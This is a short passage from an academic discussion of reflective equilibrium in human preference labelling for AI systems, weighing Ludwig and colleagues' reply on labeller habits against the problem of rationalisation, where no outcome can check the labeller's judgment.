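Ludwig and colleagues have a good reply to the point about habits, because they define reflective equilibrium by what a person chooses, not how they reach the choice. If careful checking would lead the labeller to reject the same references, the quick rejection is already at equilibrium and needs no correction. A developer would only want to remove habits that lead people to choose differently than they would with full information.

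This reply works less well against rationalisation. To find out what someone would choose after careful thought, researchers usually have to ask them to think carefully, and the answer may be a rationalisation. Researchers can settle some of these cases by checking outcomes, such as by looking up the references or watching whether a listener gets the router working. A poem or a letter of condolence may have no comparable outcome to check, and a labeller's first reaction could be as good a guide as their considered one.
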